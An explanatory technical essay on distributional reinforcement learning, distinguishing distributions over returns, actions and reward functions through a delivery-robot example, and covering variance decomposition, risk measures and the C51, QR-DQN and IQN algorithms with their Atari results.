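# Distributions over returns, actions and reward functions: three meanings of a distributional objective and the safety claims each supports

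## Three distributions in one decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program, or a robot running one) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each step. "Distributional" can describe such an agent in three different senses. The agent may predict the spread of total rewards it could collect, whereas an ordinary agent predicts only the average. It may pick its actions at random, from a distribution over actions. Or it may be unsure which objective is the right one and assign probabilities to the candidates. Safety arguments rely on all three distributions, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

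The usual mathematical framework for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The MDP also has a reward function, which defines the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state and action. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps from now counts γ^t as much as an immediate one.

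A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The notation is π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if one action always has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. Start the agent in some state, let it follow its policy, and add up the discounted rewards:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This total is the return. It may differ between runs from the same state, so it is a random variable, and its average is the value of the policy in that state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines these terms the same way. Most reinforcement learning algorithms try to maximize the value.

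### What each distribution ranges over

The return distribution is a distribution over numbers. It gives the probabilities of the returns that a policy can produce under a given reward function. In his lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare attributes the randomness in the return to the starting state, the policy, the rewards and the transitions. In one of his examples, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, and the discount is one half. The rewards are then the binary digits of the return, so the return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The value is the mean of this distribution, 1, and doesn't measure its spread.

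For each state, the policy π(a|s) is a distribution over actions. The agent's designer or the training algorithm determines this distribution.

The reward belief, P(R | data), is a probability distribution over reward functions. An agent needs one when it doesn't know for certain what the objective is. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate R and updates by Bayes' rule, so the new probability is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data if R were the true reward function. The data might be people's ratings or demonstrations of what they want.

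A small example has all three distributions. A delivery robot can take the road, for a return of 3, or cut across a lawn. Crossing the lawn gives 12 if the ground is dry and 8 if it is wet, which are equally likely, and the robot cannot tell which it is before setting off. It also does not know whether anybody minds about the lawn. Reward function 1 has no penalty for lawn damage, while reward function 2 subtracts 12 from the return for it, wet or dry. The robot gives each function probability 1/2.

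| | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 3 | 3 |
| Lawn, dry ground | 12 | 0 |
| Lawn, wet ground | 8 | −4 |
| Lawn, averaged over the weather | 10 | −2 |

The lawn rows of each column give the return distribution of a lawn crossing under one reward function. Under reward function 1, the return is equally likely to be 12 or 8. The reward belief assigns probabilities to the columns. The policy sets the probability of the road row and the combined probability of the lawn rows.

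In the bottom row of the table, the robot is unsure of the reward function, so it is unsure whether the value of crossing is 10 or −2. This distribution over averages comes from the robot's belief. In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) call a distribution of this sort the "value distribution". They study an agent that does not know the transition probabilities (they take the reward function as known, but remark that the theory extends easily to unknown ones). Each sample is the average of the return distribution in a candidate MDP drawn from the agent's beliefs. But Bellemare, Dabney and Munos had already used "value distribution" for the distribution of the random return in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, the 2017 paper behind much of the later work on return distributions. For the lawn, the 2017 usage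 gives 12 and 8 under reward function 1, or 0 and −4 under reward function 2, while the usage of Luis and colleagues gives 10 and −2. The textbook by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023), *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, is about random returns.

### What more data does

Suppose reward function 1 is right and the robot knows it. After a thousand crossings, it can estimate the chance of dry ground to within about three percentage points, but the next crossing will still have a return of either 12 or 8. More data improve the robot's estimate of the return distribution but don't narrow the distribution.

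Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, give a formula for a textbook case of this. Measurements scatter around an unknown mean with a known variance σ², and the prior belief about that mean has variance τ². After n measurements, the variance of the prediction for the next one is

σ² + σ²τ² / (σ² + nτ²).

More measurements shrink the right-hand term towards zero but do not change σ². With both variances set to 1, the total is 2 before any data, 1.1 after nine measurements and 1.01 after ninety-nine, and it never falls below 1.

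A policy's action probabilities are chosen, so they don't represent an unknown that data could resolve. If the robot flips a fair coin between road and lawn, it does so because its designer or its training set those probabilities, and it could stop tomorrow. Training does change policies in response to data, but it uses the data to choose the probabilities, not to discover them.

The robot's belief about the reward function can narrow to a single function if the data distinguish between the two. The road pays 3 under both, so no number of road trips changes the robot's initial belief of 1/2 in each. One lawn crossing is enough to identify the reward function if the robot observes its reward afterwards. A reward of 12 or 8 means reward function 1, and 0 or −4 means reward function 2.

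### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is randomness in outcomes that remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. The robot's uncertainty about the weather is aleatoric, while its uncertainty about the reward function is epistemic. In the formula above, σ² is the aleatoric part and the shrinking term is the epistemic part.

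As the road trips show, more training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although many papers define it as the uncertainty that more training data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a construction in which all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips that carry no information. A hidden bit fixes the labels in another region, where the agent has to predict. No amount of training data reduces the agent's uncertainty there, but a single label from that region removes it. Young concludes that "reducible" makes sense only relative to a way of collecting data. He also shows that if a small fraction η of the data comes from the informative region, the amount of data needed grows as 1/η. A robot that crosses the lawn on one trip in a thousand should therefore expect to make about a thousand trips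 before it learns anything about lawns.

Measuring an additional variable can often reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out. If the robot has a moisture sensor, the weather is no longer random to it, at least for the trip it is about to make.

The two quantities are also hard to estimate. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that under a good estimate, an agent should become more confident in an environment the longer it trains there. They note that Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method that switches off random parts of a neural network and measures how much its outputs vary, provably fails to concentrate as data accumulate. An estimate labelled "epistemic" may therefore stay large even after the agent has learned what it didn't know.

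Luis and colleagues count the agent's random choice of action as aleatoric uncertainty, together with the randomness of the environment, whereas Charpentier and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty by the environment alone. Neither definition is wrong, but the robot's coin is hard to classify. More data will not remove its randomness, which makes it look aleatoric, yet the robot can remove it at will, which it cannot do with the randomness of the rain.

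*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because researchers have given them too many meanings, and for starting instead from the decision and its losses. That seems to go further than the robot example requires. The two terms are adequate as long as we state what the agent can observe and treat its own random choices separately.

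### How far one distribution is from another

Much of the later argument needs a measure of the gap between two distributions, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over the same options x,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

The divergence is zero when p and q agree, and it grows as p puts more weight on options that q makes unlikely. The order of p and q matters. If the robot switches from flipping a fair coin to always taking the lawn, the divergence of the new policy from the old one is log 2, about 0.69, but the divergence of the old policy from the new one is infinite, because the new policy gives the road probability zero.

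KL divergence is most often applied to policies, because a common training method penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy, and the best policy under that penalty is usually random. It can also be applied to beliefs. If a robot starts with probability 1/2 on each of two reward functions and becomes certain of the first, the KL divergence of its new belief from its old one is log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is the same when a robot goes from choosing evenly between two actions to always choosing one, so a value of 0.69 may mean either that the robot has committed to an action or that it has learned what people want.

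### Splitting the variance

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, raises the same problem in a worse form. Let the robot flip a fair coin between road and lawn. From its standpoint three things are now random: the action, the reward function and the weather. Half the time the return is 3, and each of the four lawn outcomes (12, 8, 0 and −4) has probability 1/8. The mean is 3.5 and the variance 20.25. (This mixes the return distributions for the two reward functions, each weighted by the robot's belief in it.)

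How much of the 20.25 comes from each source? The standard tool is the law of total variance. For any variable X,

Var(Z) = Var( E[Z | X] ) + E[ Var(Z | X) ].

The variance of the return equals the variance of the average return across values of X, plus the average variance that remains once X is known. One can apply the law again to the remaining variance with another variable, and so on.

The reward function, taken first, contributes 3² = 9 to the variance, because the average return under each reward function is 3 away from the overall mean. That average is 6.5 under reward function 1, halfway between 3 for the road and 10 for the lawn, and 0.5 under reward function 2, halfway between 3 and −2. The action contributes 9.25, the average of its variances under the two reward functions. The coin flip gives an average return of 3 or 10 under reward function 1, with variance 12.25, and 3 or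 −2 under reward function 2, with variance 6.25. The weather contributes the remaining 2. It shifts the return from a lawn crossing by 2 in either direction, which is a variance of 4, but the lawn is crossed only half the time.

If we instead split the variance by action first, the action contributes only 0.25, because the road averages 3 and the lawn averages 4 over both reward functions. The reward function makes no difference on the road, but on the lawn it gives either 10 or −2, a variance of 36. The action is the lawn half the time, so the reward function contributes 18. The weather again contributes 2.

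| Order of conditioning | Reward function | Action | Weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function, action, weather | 9 | 9.25 | 2 | 20.25 |
| Action, reward function, weather | 18 | 0.25 | 2 | 20.25 |
| Weather, reward function, action | 9 | 10.25 | 1 | 20.25 |

The calculations in the top two rows are both correct. The coin and the robot's ignorance of its objective matter about equally in the first row, but in the second the coin hardly matters and the ignorance accounts for almost nine tenths of the variance.

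They differ because the action and the reward function interact. On its own, the reward function accounts for 9 and the action for 0.25. Their interaction accounts for another 9, because the reward function matters only if the robot crosses the lawn, and the coin's choice of action gains 7 or loses 5 depending on which reward function is right. This shared 9 is assigned to whichever of the two comes later in the order, raising the action's share from 0.25 to 9.25 or the reward function's from 9 to 18. The weather also interacts slightly with the action, since rain doesn't matter on the road, so the weather's share drops from 2 to 1 when it comes first.

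Statisticians know this behaviour well. The total variance is the same in every order, but the shares can change. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (Chaudhuri et al., 2024) shows that with two conditioning variables, only the innermost term, the variance left when both are known, is sure to stay the same when the order changes. In the robot's case, that term is the 2 for the weather in the top two rows. A source's share can also fall to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the number of trials is random and its average rate is unknown. Uncertainty about the rate contributes to the variance in one order but not in the other, because the rate adds nothing once the number of trials is known.

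So a statement such as "most of this agent's uncertainty is about its objective" is meaningful only with a stated order of conditioning. The total variance alone is even less informative, because the same total can come from different sources. A robot that knows reward function 1 is right, knows the ground is dry, and flips its coin gets 12 or 3, with variance 20.25, all of it from the action. In a slightly changed example, a robot always crosses the dry lawn but does not know whether the penalty for damage is 0 or 9. It also faces 12 or 3 at even odds, but all of the variance comes from the reward function. In another variant, the robot knows that damage carries no penalty and always crosses, but the lawn is so muddy when wet that the return falls to 3. It again faces 12 or 3 at even odds, with all of the variance coming from the weather.

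These robots' returns have the same distribution, not just the same variance, so they score the same on every risk measure (a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number, such as the average of the worst tenth). Yet the sensible remedy is different for each robot. The robot with the coin should stop flipping it. The robot that does not know the cost of damage should ask the lawn's owner. The robot on the muddy lawn cannot find out about tomorrow's rain by asking, but it can buy a sensor, take the road, or accept the risk.

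Claims that an agent is safer because it is distributional need the same care. One claim is that an agent that considers the whole spread of its returns will avoid rare disasters. Another is that an agent that keeps some randomness in its actions will do tolerably well even if its reward function is somewhat wrong. A third is that an agent that is unsure of its reward function will let a person overrule it or switch it off. For each claim, we need to ask which distribution it requires and what else must be true for it to hold.

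## When only the average matters

An agent that maximizes expected reward can have all three distributions and still behave as if it had none. Each case has a short proof, and all three use the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

### Averaging the returns

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate Q(s,a), the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They refine the estimate with the Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The new estimate is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average of the old estimates at the next state S′ and next action A′:

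Q_new(s,a) = E[R(s,a)] + γ E[Q(S′,A′)].

A distributional algorithm stores a random return Z(s,a) for each state and action, and updates its whole distribution:

Z_new(s,a) is distributed like R(s,a) + γ Z(S′,A′).

The mean of the distributional update is E[R(s,a)] plus γ times the average mean of Z at the next state and action. If Z had mean Q everywhere before the update, this is the ordinary update, so Z_new has mean Q_new, and by induction the means stay equal after every later update. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) proved this in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* and extended it to agents that pick A′ by its mean return. Two agents that start with the same means, see the same data and act on the means will therefore choose the same actions, provided they break ties the same way.

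Suppose the delivery robot is given the correct reward function, reward function 1. A distributional robot stores "12 or 8, equally likely" for the lawn, and an ordinary robot stores the average, 10. Both compare an average of 10 for the lawn with 3 for the road, and both cross the lawn. If the robot first loads the parcel for a reward of 1, and the discount is one half, the distributional robot computes 7 or 5 for the whole job, and the ordinary robot computes their average, 6.

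The agreement survives learning from samples. Say both robots give each new observation a weight of 0.1, and the next crossing is wet and returns 8. The distributional robot moves to 12 with probability 0.45 and 8 with probability 0.55, which has mean 9.8. The ordinary robot computes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8, also 9.8. It even survives the rounding that practical algorithms need. C51, the algorithm that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, only allows returns on a fixed grid, and splits the probability of any other return between its two neighbours. On a grid with points at 5 and 10, a return of 8 becomes 5 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.6, and the mean is still 8. (The grid has to be wide enough to cover every possible return.)

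These proofs are for the tabular case, where the agent keeps a separate entry for each state and action. Larger problems need function approximation, in which one set of adjustable weights produces the predictions for all states. Lyle and colleagues show that the agreement still holds for linear approximation if the algorithm adjusts cumulative probabilities (the chance that the return is at most some number) and its predicted probabilities initially sum to 1. Gradient steps on the probabilities of individual returns break the agreement even in the tabular case. Nonlinear approximation, which includes neural networks, can also break it.

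Their experiments fit this pattern. On a 12-by-12 grid world, the cumulative version performed identically to ordinary Q-learning with the same random seed, while the other version did better on some seeds and worse on others. With linear approximation, an ordinary algorithm learned faster than the distributional ones on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a double pendulum. With a two-layer neural network, C51 generally beat the ordinary algorithm, although both eventually reached the same score. A second distributional algorithm did worse than C51, especially on the pendulum.

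So distributional training can change how an agent with a neural network behaves, but it does not make the agent cautious. C51 still picks the action with the highest mean. *Intrinsic Benefits of Categorical Distributional Loss* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) splits the training loss of C51-type algorithms into two terms. One is equivalent to the ordinary loss in the limit of a fine grid and a sufficiently flexible network. The other encourages the agent to explore states where its predicted distribution does not yet capture the uncertainty in the environment. This may well speed up learning, but it draws the agent towards outcomes it predicts badly, which someone worried about rare disasters would not want.

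### Averaging the actions

A known, finite MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. To see why, let μ(s,a) be the discounted share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The value of a policy is then

(1/(1−γ)) Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a),

which is linear in μ. The agent can't choose μ freely, because the time it spends in a state has to match the rate at which it arrives there. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, write this as one linear equation per state:

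Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1−γ)ν(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′),

where ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the right-hand sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. Together with the requirement that no share is negative, these equations confine μ to a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and corners. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner.

The corners are deterministic policies. At a corner, there are at most as many positive shares as equations that constrain them, and there is one equation for each visited state. Every visited state needs at least one positive share, so it has exactly one, and the agent always takes the same action there. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives the corresponding proof for agents that maximize their long-run average reward per step.

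For the robot, the polytope is a line segment. If the robot crosses the lawn with probability p, its value is 3 + 7p under reward function 1 and 3 − 5p under reward function 2. The best choice is p = 1 under the first and p = 0 under the second. Flipping a fair coin gives a value halfway between those of the two pure choices, so it can never beat both. Random choice can match the best action only when several actions tie for best.

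### Averaging the reward functions

The same linearity disposes of the reward belief. Fix a policy. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the shares μ(s,a) do not depend on which reward function is right, so the expected value over the belief is

E[ Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a) ] = Σ μ(s,a) E[R(s,a)],

leaving out the factor 1/(1−γ) on both sides. The right-hand side is the policy's value under a single reward function, the average one. Since this holds for every policy, the policy that is best for the averaged function is also best for the belief.

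Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), a paper on inferring reward functions from an expert's behaviour. Because of this result, an agent doesn't have to plan for every candidate reward function separately. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the result to regret, which is how much less value a policy achieves than the best policy for the true reward function. Expected regret is the expected best possible value minus the policy's expected value. The choice of policy changes only the policy's expected value, so a policy that is optimal for the averaged reward function also minimizes expected regret.

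The robot assigns probability 1/2 to each reward function, so the averaged function subtracts 6 for lawn damage. Crossing the lawn is then worth 10 − 6 = 4, while taking the road is worth 3. A robot that holds the full belief also gets 4 for crossing, by averaging 10 and −2, so both robots cross. Choosing between crossing and the road by a fair coin flip is worth 3.5 by either calculation. The two options tie only if the robot's probability for reward function 2 is exactly 7/12, when crossing is worth 3.

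An agent that maximizes the mean under a fixed belief is therefore an ordinary agent with one fixed reward function, so any danger in optimizing a single, possibly wrong objective remains.

Averaging candidate reward functions can favour behaviour that is optimal under none of them. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the averaged function's best policy may be inconsistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose there is also a gravel path, worth 6 under reward function 1 and 2.5 under reward function 2. Its average, 4.25, is higher than that of either the lawn or the road. But someone who knew that damage carried no penalty would take the lawn, and someone who knew that it carried a penalty of 12 would take the road, so nobody who knew the objective would take the path. This is a good reason not to use the averaged function to predict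 what people will do, but the path is still a sensible hedge for a robot that can't find out more about the objective.

Ramachandran and Amir also claim more than their proof supports. An agent that might start in any of several states has a separate loss in each, and they state as a theorem that the averaged function is best under any p-norm, a standard family of measures for combining these losses. The linear argument works if we add the losses, but not if we take the largest one.

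A counterexample adds a second depot, where the robot chooses between a towpath, worth 0, and a meadow, worth 10 under reward function 1 and −12 under reward function 2. A robot that maximizes the averaged function takes the lawn at the first depot and the towpath at the second. Its losses at the two depots are 0 and 10 under reward function 1 and 5 and 0 under reward function 2, so the larger of the two losses averages 7.5. If the robot takes the road at the first depot instead, its losses are 7 and 10 under reward function 1 and 0 at both depots under reward function 2, so the larger loss averages only 5.

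The assumption of known transition probabilities also matters. Suppose the robot is also unsure whether its wheels damage grass, and gives this probability 1/2. If damage and the owner's concern are independent, the expected charge for crossing is 3. If the owner objects only because the wheels do damage grass, so that the two always go together, it is 6. Multiplying the average chance of damage by the average penalty gives 3 in both cases, because averaging the reward function separately ignores any correlation between damage and the owner's concern.

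### What makes each distribution matter again

The return distribution matters when the agent uses a risk measure other than the mean. Under the averaged reward function, crossing the lawn returns 6 on dry ground and 2 on wet. A robot that judges each option by the average of its worst half (a case of conditional value at risk, CVaR) scores the lawn at 2 and the road at 3, so it takes the road. With this measure, it also matters whether the robot averages its reward functions beforehand. If it uses the full belief instead, the lawn's possible returns are 12, 8, 0 and −4, and the worst half averages −2 rather than 2.

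A milder risk measure may not change the robot's choice. The exponential utility is (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)], and negative values of λ give extra weight to bad outcomes. Under the averaged function, the lawn scores about 3.8 with λ = −0.1 and about 2.7 with λ = −1, so only the more risk-averse robot switches to the road.

Storing the full return distribution does not guarantee that an agent can optimize whatever risk measure its designer picks. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that, in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous measures that step-by-step Bellman planning is guaranteed to optimize are the mean and the exponential utilities, or measures that rank distributions the same way. Optimizing these does not require the full distribution. For other measures, the best action can depend on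 rewards already collected. Suppose the robot wants the best chance of a total of at least 5, and crossing the lawn gives 6 or 2 while taking the road gives 3. It should take the road if it has already collected 2, because it is then certain to reach 5, but cross the lawn if it has collected nothing, because the road would leave it at 3. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) solve many such problems by adding a running total of past rewards to the state.

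Four things can make it worthwhile to choose actions at random. The first is a penalty on the policy itself, such as a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. This penalty makes the objective nonlinear in μ, so its maximum can lie away from the corners.

A constraint on averages keeps the objective linear but cuts through the polytope and creates new corners. If the lawn's owner allows crossings on at most 30% of trips on average, then under the averaged function the robot's best policy is to cross with probability 0.3, for a value of 3.3. A rule that bans crossing would require no randomness. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state problem in which, among policies that ignore time and history, the only optimal one takes each of two actions with probability 1/2. For a class of undiscounted problems with J constraints,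 *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) shows that little randomness is needed, because a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is enough.

Hidden state means the agent can't tell some situations apart. Montúfar and colleagues give an example with n states that all look the same to the agent. Each state has one correct action, which gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random state. Every other action gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent without memory that always takes the same action soon gets stuck and averages −1 per step. With ten states, an agent that chooses uniformly at random averages −0.8. But an agent that remembers its failures can try the actions in turn, without randomness, and average about −0.64. An agent therefore needs random choice to deal with hidden state only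 if its memory is too limited.

Randomness also helps against an opponent who can anticipate the agent. If a thief knows the robot's policy and can wait on one of two equally good roads, a robot that always takes the same road is always robbed, while one that flips a coin loses half its parcels on average. The opponent may even be imaginary, since Brekelmans and colleagues show that a penalty on the policy is equivalent to a game against an adversary who alters the reward function within limits.

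The reward belief matters if the agent can learn more before it finishes acting. Suppose the robot has two deliveries to make, with no discounting, and gives reward function 2 a probability of 2/3. The lawn is then worth 2 on average, less than the road's 3, so a robot that holds only the averaged function takes the road twice and gets 6. A robot with the full belief can cross the lawn once and observe its reward. If damage carries no penalty, it crosses again and gets 10 for the second delivery. Otherwise it takes the road and gets 3. Its expected total is 2 for the first delivery plus 16/3 for the second, or about 7.3.

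The proof fails here because the second action depends on which reward function is right, so the shares μ(s,a) also depend on it. Bayesian reinforcement learning handles this by assigning values to policies that adapt to the agent's current belief, as *Inferential Induction* (2020) does for unknown MDPs. Asking a person could give the robot the same information without damaging the lawn. The extra value comes from being able to act on the answer, so the robot gains nothing from uncertainty it will never resolve.

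The belief also matters if the agent combines the reward functions by some rule other than the mean. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies value at risk, a near-worst-case measure, to a belief inferred from demonstrations. A robot that considers only the worst candidate function compares −2 with 3 and takes the road. If the robot instead minimizes its worst-case expected regret, random action is again worthwhile. Crossing with probability 7/12 limits the expected regret to about 2.9 whichever function is right, whereas always crossing risks a regret of 5 and never crossing risks 7.

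The table gives the best policy for a single delivery under several rules. The weather and the robot's belief (probability 1/2 for each reward function) are the same in every row.

| Rule for choosing | Probability of crossing the lawn |
|---|---|
| Highest mean | 1 |
| Highest mean, minus the KL divergence from a fair coin | 0.73 |
| Smallest worst-case expected regret | 0.58 |
| Highest mean, with crossings on at most 30% of trips | 0.3 |
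| Highest average over the worst half of returns | 0 |
| Highest value under the worst reward function | 0 |

We can't tell whether this robot will drive over the lawn just from knowing that it predicts its full return distribution and is unsure of its objective. Having a distribution is therefore not a safety property by itself, and a safety claim based on one also has to specify the rule the agent uses to turn the distribution into a choice.

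## Distributions over returns: predicting the spread of outcomes

An agent can apply a risk measure to its returns only if it can predict how they are distributed. Operations researchers worked on this problem from the 1970s, mostly for special purposes such as risk-averse planning. In 2017, Bellemare and colleagues trained a neural network mainly to predict the return distribution.

### The distributional Bellman equation

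The previous section described how a distributional algorithm updates its predictions. The return distribution of a fixed policy is the one that this update leaves unchanged, so it satisfies the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R(s,a) + γ Z(S′,A′).

The symbol =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same distribution.

The agent can find this distribution by starting from any guess and repeating the update. Bellemare and colleagues proved that this converges, using the Wasserstein distance to measure the error. This distance is the average gap between outcomes of equal rank when the outcomes of each distribution are sorted from worst to best. Adding the same reward to both distributions doesn't change the gaps, and discounting multiplies them by γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 3.5 after ten updates. KL divergence would not work here, because a guaranteed return of 8 and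 a guaranteed return of 8.1 are infinitely far apart by that measure, and remain so after discounting.

The guarantee weakens when the agent improves its policy as it learns. The means still converge, but the distributions may not. Suppose the road gives a return of exactly 10 and the lawn gives 12 or 8 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 10, so the prediction for the step before can alternate forever between "certainly 10" and "12 or 8", depending on how the agent breaks ties. This doesn't harm an agent that acts on the mean, but it would matter to anyone who used the predicted spread as a warning signal.

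### C51 step by step

DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 agent that learned to play Atari video games, uses a neural network to predict the average return of each action. C51 modifies DQN so that the network instead outputs 51 probabilities per action, one for each return on a grid from −10 to 10.

A coarser grid of 0, 5 and 10 is enough to follow one update. The robot receives a reward of 1 for loading a parcel and arrives at the street corner. The discount is 0.9.

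1. The agent computes the mean return of each action at the corner and picks the highest. Say that this action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability.
2. It discounts each of these returns and adds the reward. The 0 becomes 1, and the 10 becomes 10.
3. It projects the results back onto the grid. The 10 is already a grid point. The 1 lies a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so its probability of 0.5 splits into 0.4 at 0 and 0.1 at 5. The target is now (0.4, 0.1, 0.5).
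4. It compares the target m with the network's current prediction p for loading the parcel, using the cross-entropy loss −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ. If the network gives each grid point a third, the loss is 1.10. A perfect match would bring it down to 0.94.
5. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. A frozen older copy of the network supplies the predictions for the corner, so that the target doesn't move with every adjustment.

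The projection still preserves the mean but raises the variance from 20.25 to 22.25. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that preserving the mean in this way overestimates the variance. Cross-entropy also ignores distance, so the loss is the same whether probability is misplaced on the grid point next to the right one or on one at the far end.

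The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart returns are, but an agent that learns from sampled transitions generally can't minimize it by gradient descent, so C51 uses cross-entropy instead. This left a gap between the convergence proof and the algorithm. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) partly closed the gap by tying the projection to the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities, and proving convergence for sample-based categorical algorithms.

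### Quantile methods

C51 learns a probability for each of a fixed set of returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which instead learns the returns and gives each one a fixed, equal probability. With four quantiles, for example, the network predicts the returns at the 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% ranks, and each return represents a quarter of the distribution.

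If a sampled target lies above θ, the estimate at rank τ, then θ rises by ατ, where α is a small step size. If the target lies below, θ falls by α(1−τ). At the 12.5% rank, a downward step is seven times as large as an upward one, so the estimate settles where one target in eight falls below it. This method requires neither a preset range of returns nor a projection. The Atari experiments used 200 quantiles per action and a smoothed version of this rule.

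Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take the rank τ as an input, so they can give the return at any rank. Training draws the ranks at random, and eight per update were enough for most of the benefit.

### The Atari results

The standard test was a set of 57 Atari games, with scores expressed as a percentage of a human player's. Bellemare and colleagues tuned C51 on five games and then ran it on all 57, for 200 million frames each. They recorded the best evaluation score reached during training.

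| Agent | What the network predicts for each action | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Average return | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | Probabilities of 51 fixed returns | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | Returns at 200 fixed ranks | 915% | 211% |
| IQN | Return at any rank | 1,019% | 218% |

C51 beat DQN on 50 of the 57 games. It still did better when the emulator randomly ignored a quarter of the agent's actions, which makes memorizing a sequence of moves less effective.

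The means, however, are sensitive to single games. The first published mean for C51, 1,010%, was too high entirely because of Atlantis, where some episodes had run past the usual 30-minute limit. Applying the limit cut that game's score from 22,824% to 5,199%. The medians are more trustworthy, but they also vary between papers. The IQN paper reports a median of 193% for QR-DQN, averaged over three training runs, while the original QR-DQN paper reports 211%.

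All the agents in the table choose actions by their mean return, so the gains don't come from caution. In Space Invaders, C51 assigned a substantial probability to a return of zero for three actions that would fire the laser too early and lose the game, but it used only the mean of each distribution to choose an action.

Bellemare and colleagues offered several explanations for why predicting the distribution helps. An agent that approximates values may keep switching between actions of nearly equal value, and training on distributions may smooth out the effect of this switching. The agent may also be unable to tell some states apart, and then a distribution with two peaks is a steadier target than an average. Fifty-one probabilities also give the network more to learn from than one number does, and cross-entropy is an easy loss to minimize.

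The experiments don't single out one of these explanations. A version of C51 with only two grid points and one free parameter beat DQN on three of the five tuning games. That parameter sets the mean and can't carry separate information about the spread, so the improvement probably came from the loss. But scores rose as the grid became finer, and *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concluded that a better-behaved loss can't be the only reason for C51's performance. Dabney and colleagues expected IQN to approach DQN's scores if it trained on one rank at a time, since it would lose the benefit of extra predictions. But on six games, IQN trained this way still had a long-run score about three times DQN's.

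Similar gains were possible without a return distribution. Munchausen-DQN predicts only average returns, but it uses a random policy and adds a term for the policy's log-probabilities to the reward. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) reports that it outperformed C51. Combining the same change with IQN set a new record.

### Two risk measures

Conditional value at risk averages the worst fraction α of outcomes (the previous section used α = 1/2):

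CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the return at rank τ. At α = 1 it equals the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome. An agent with 200 quantiles can estimate CVaR at 10% by averaging the lowest 20. With IQN, it samples ranks between 0 and 0.1 instead of between 0 and 1.

The entropic risk measure is the exponential utility from the previous section with a negative λ. Writing β for −λ gives

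ERM_β(Z) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)].

For small β, the entropic measure is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. A lawn crossing that returns 12 or 8 with equal probability has mean 10 and variance 4, so it scores about 9.8 when β is 0.1. As β grows, the score falls towards 8. CVaR ignores differences among outcomes above its cut-off, whereas the entropic measure uses every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight.

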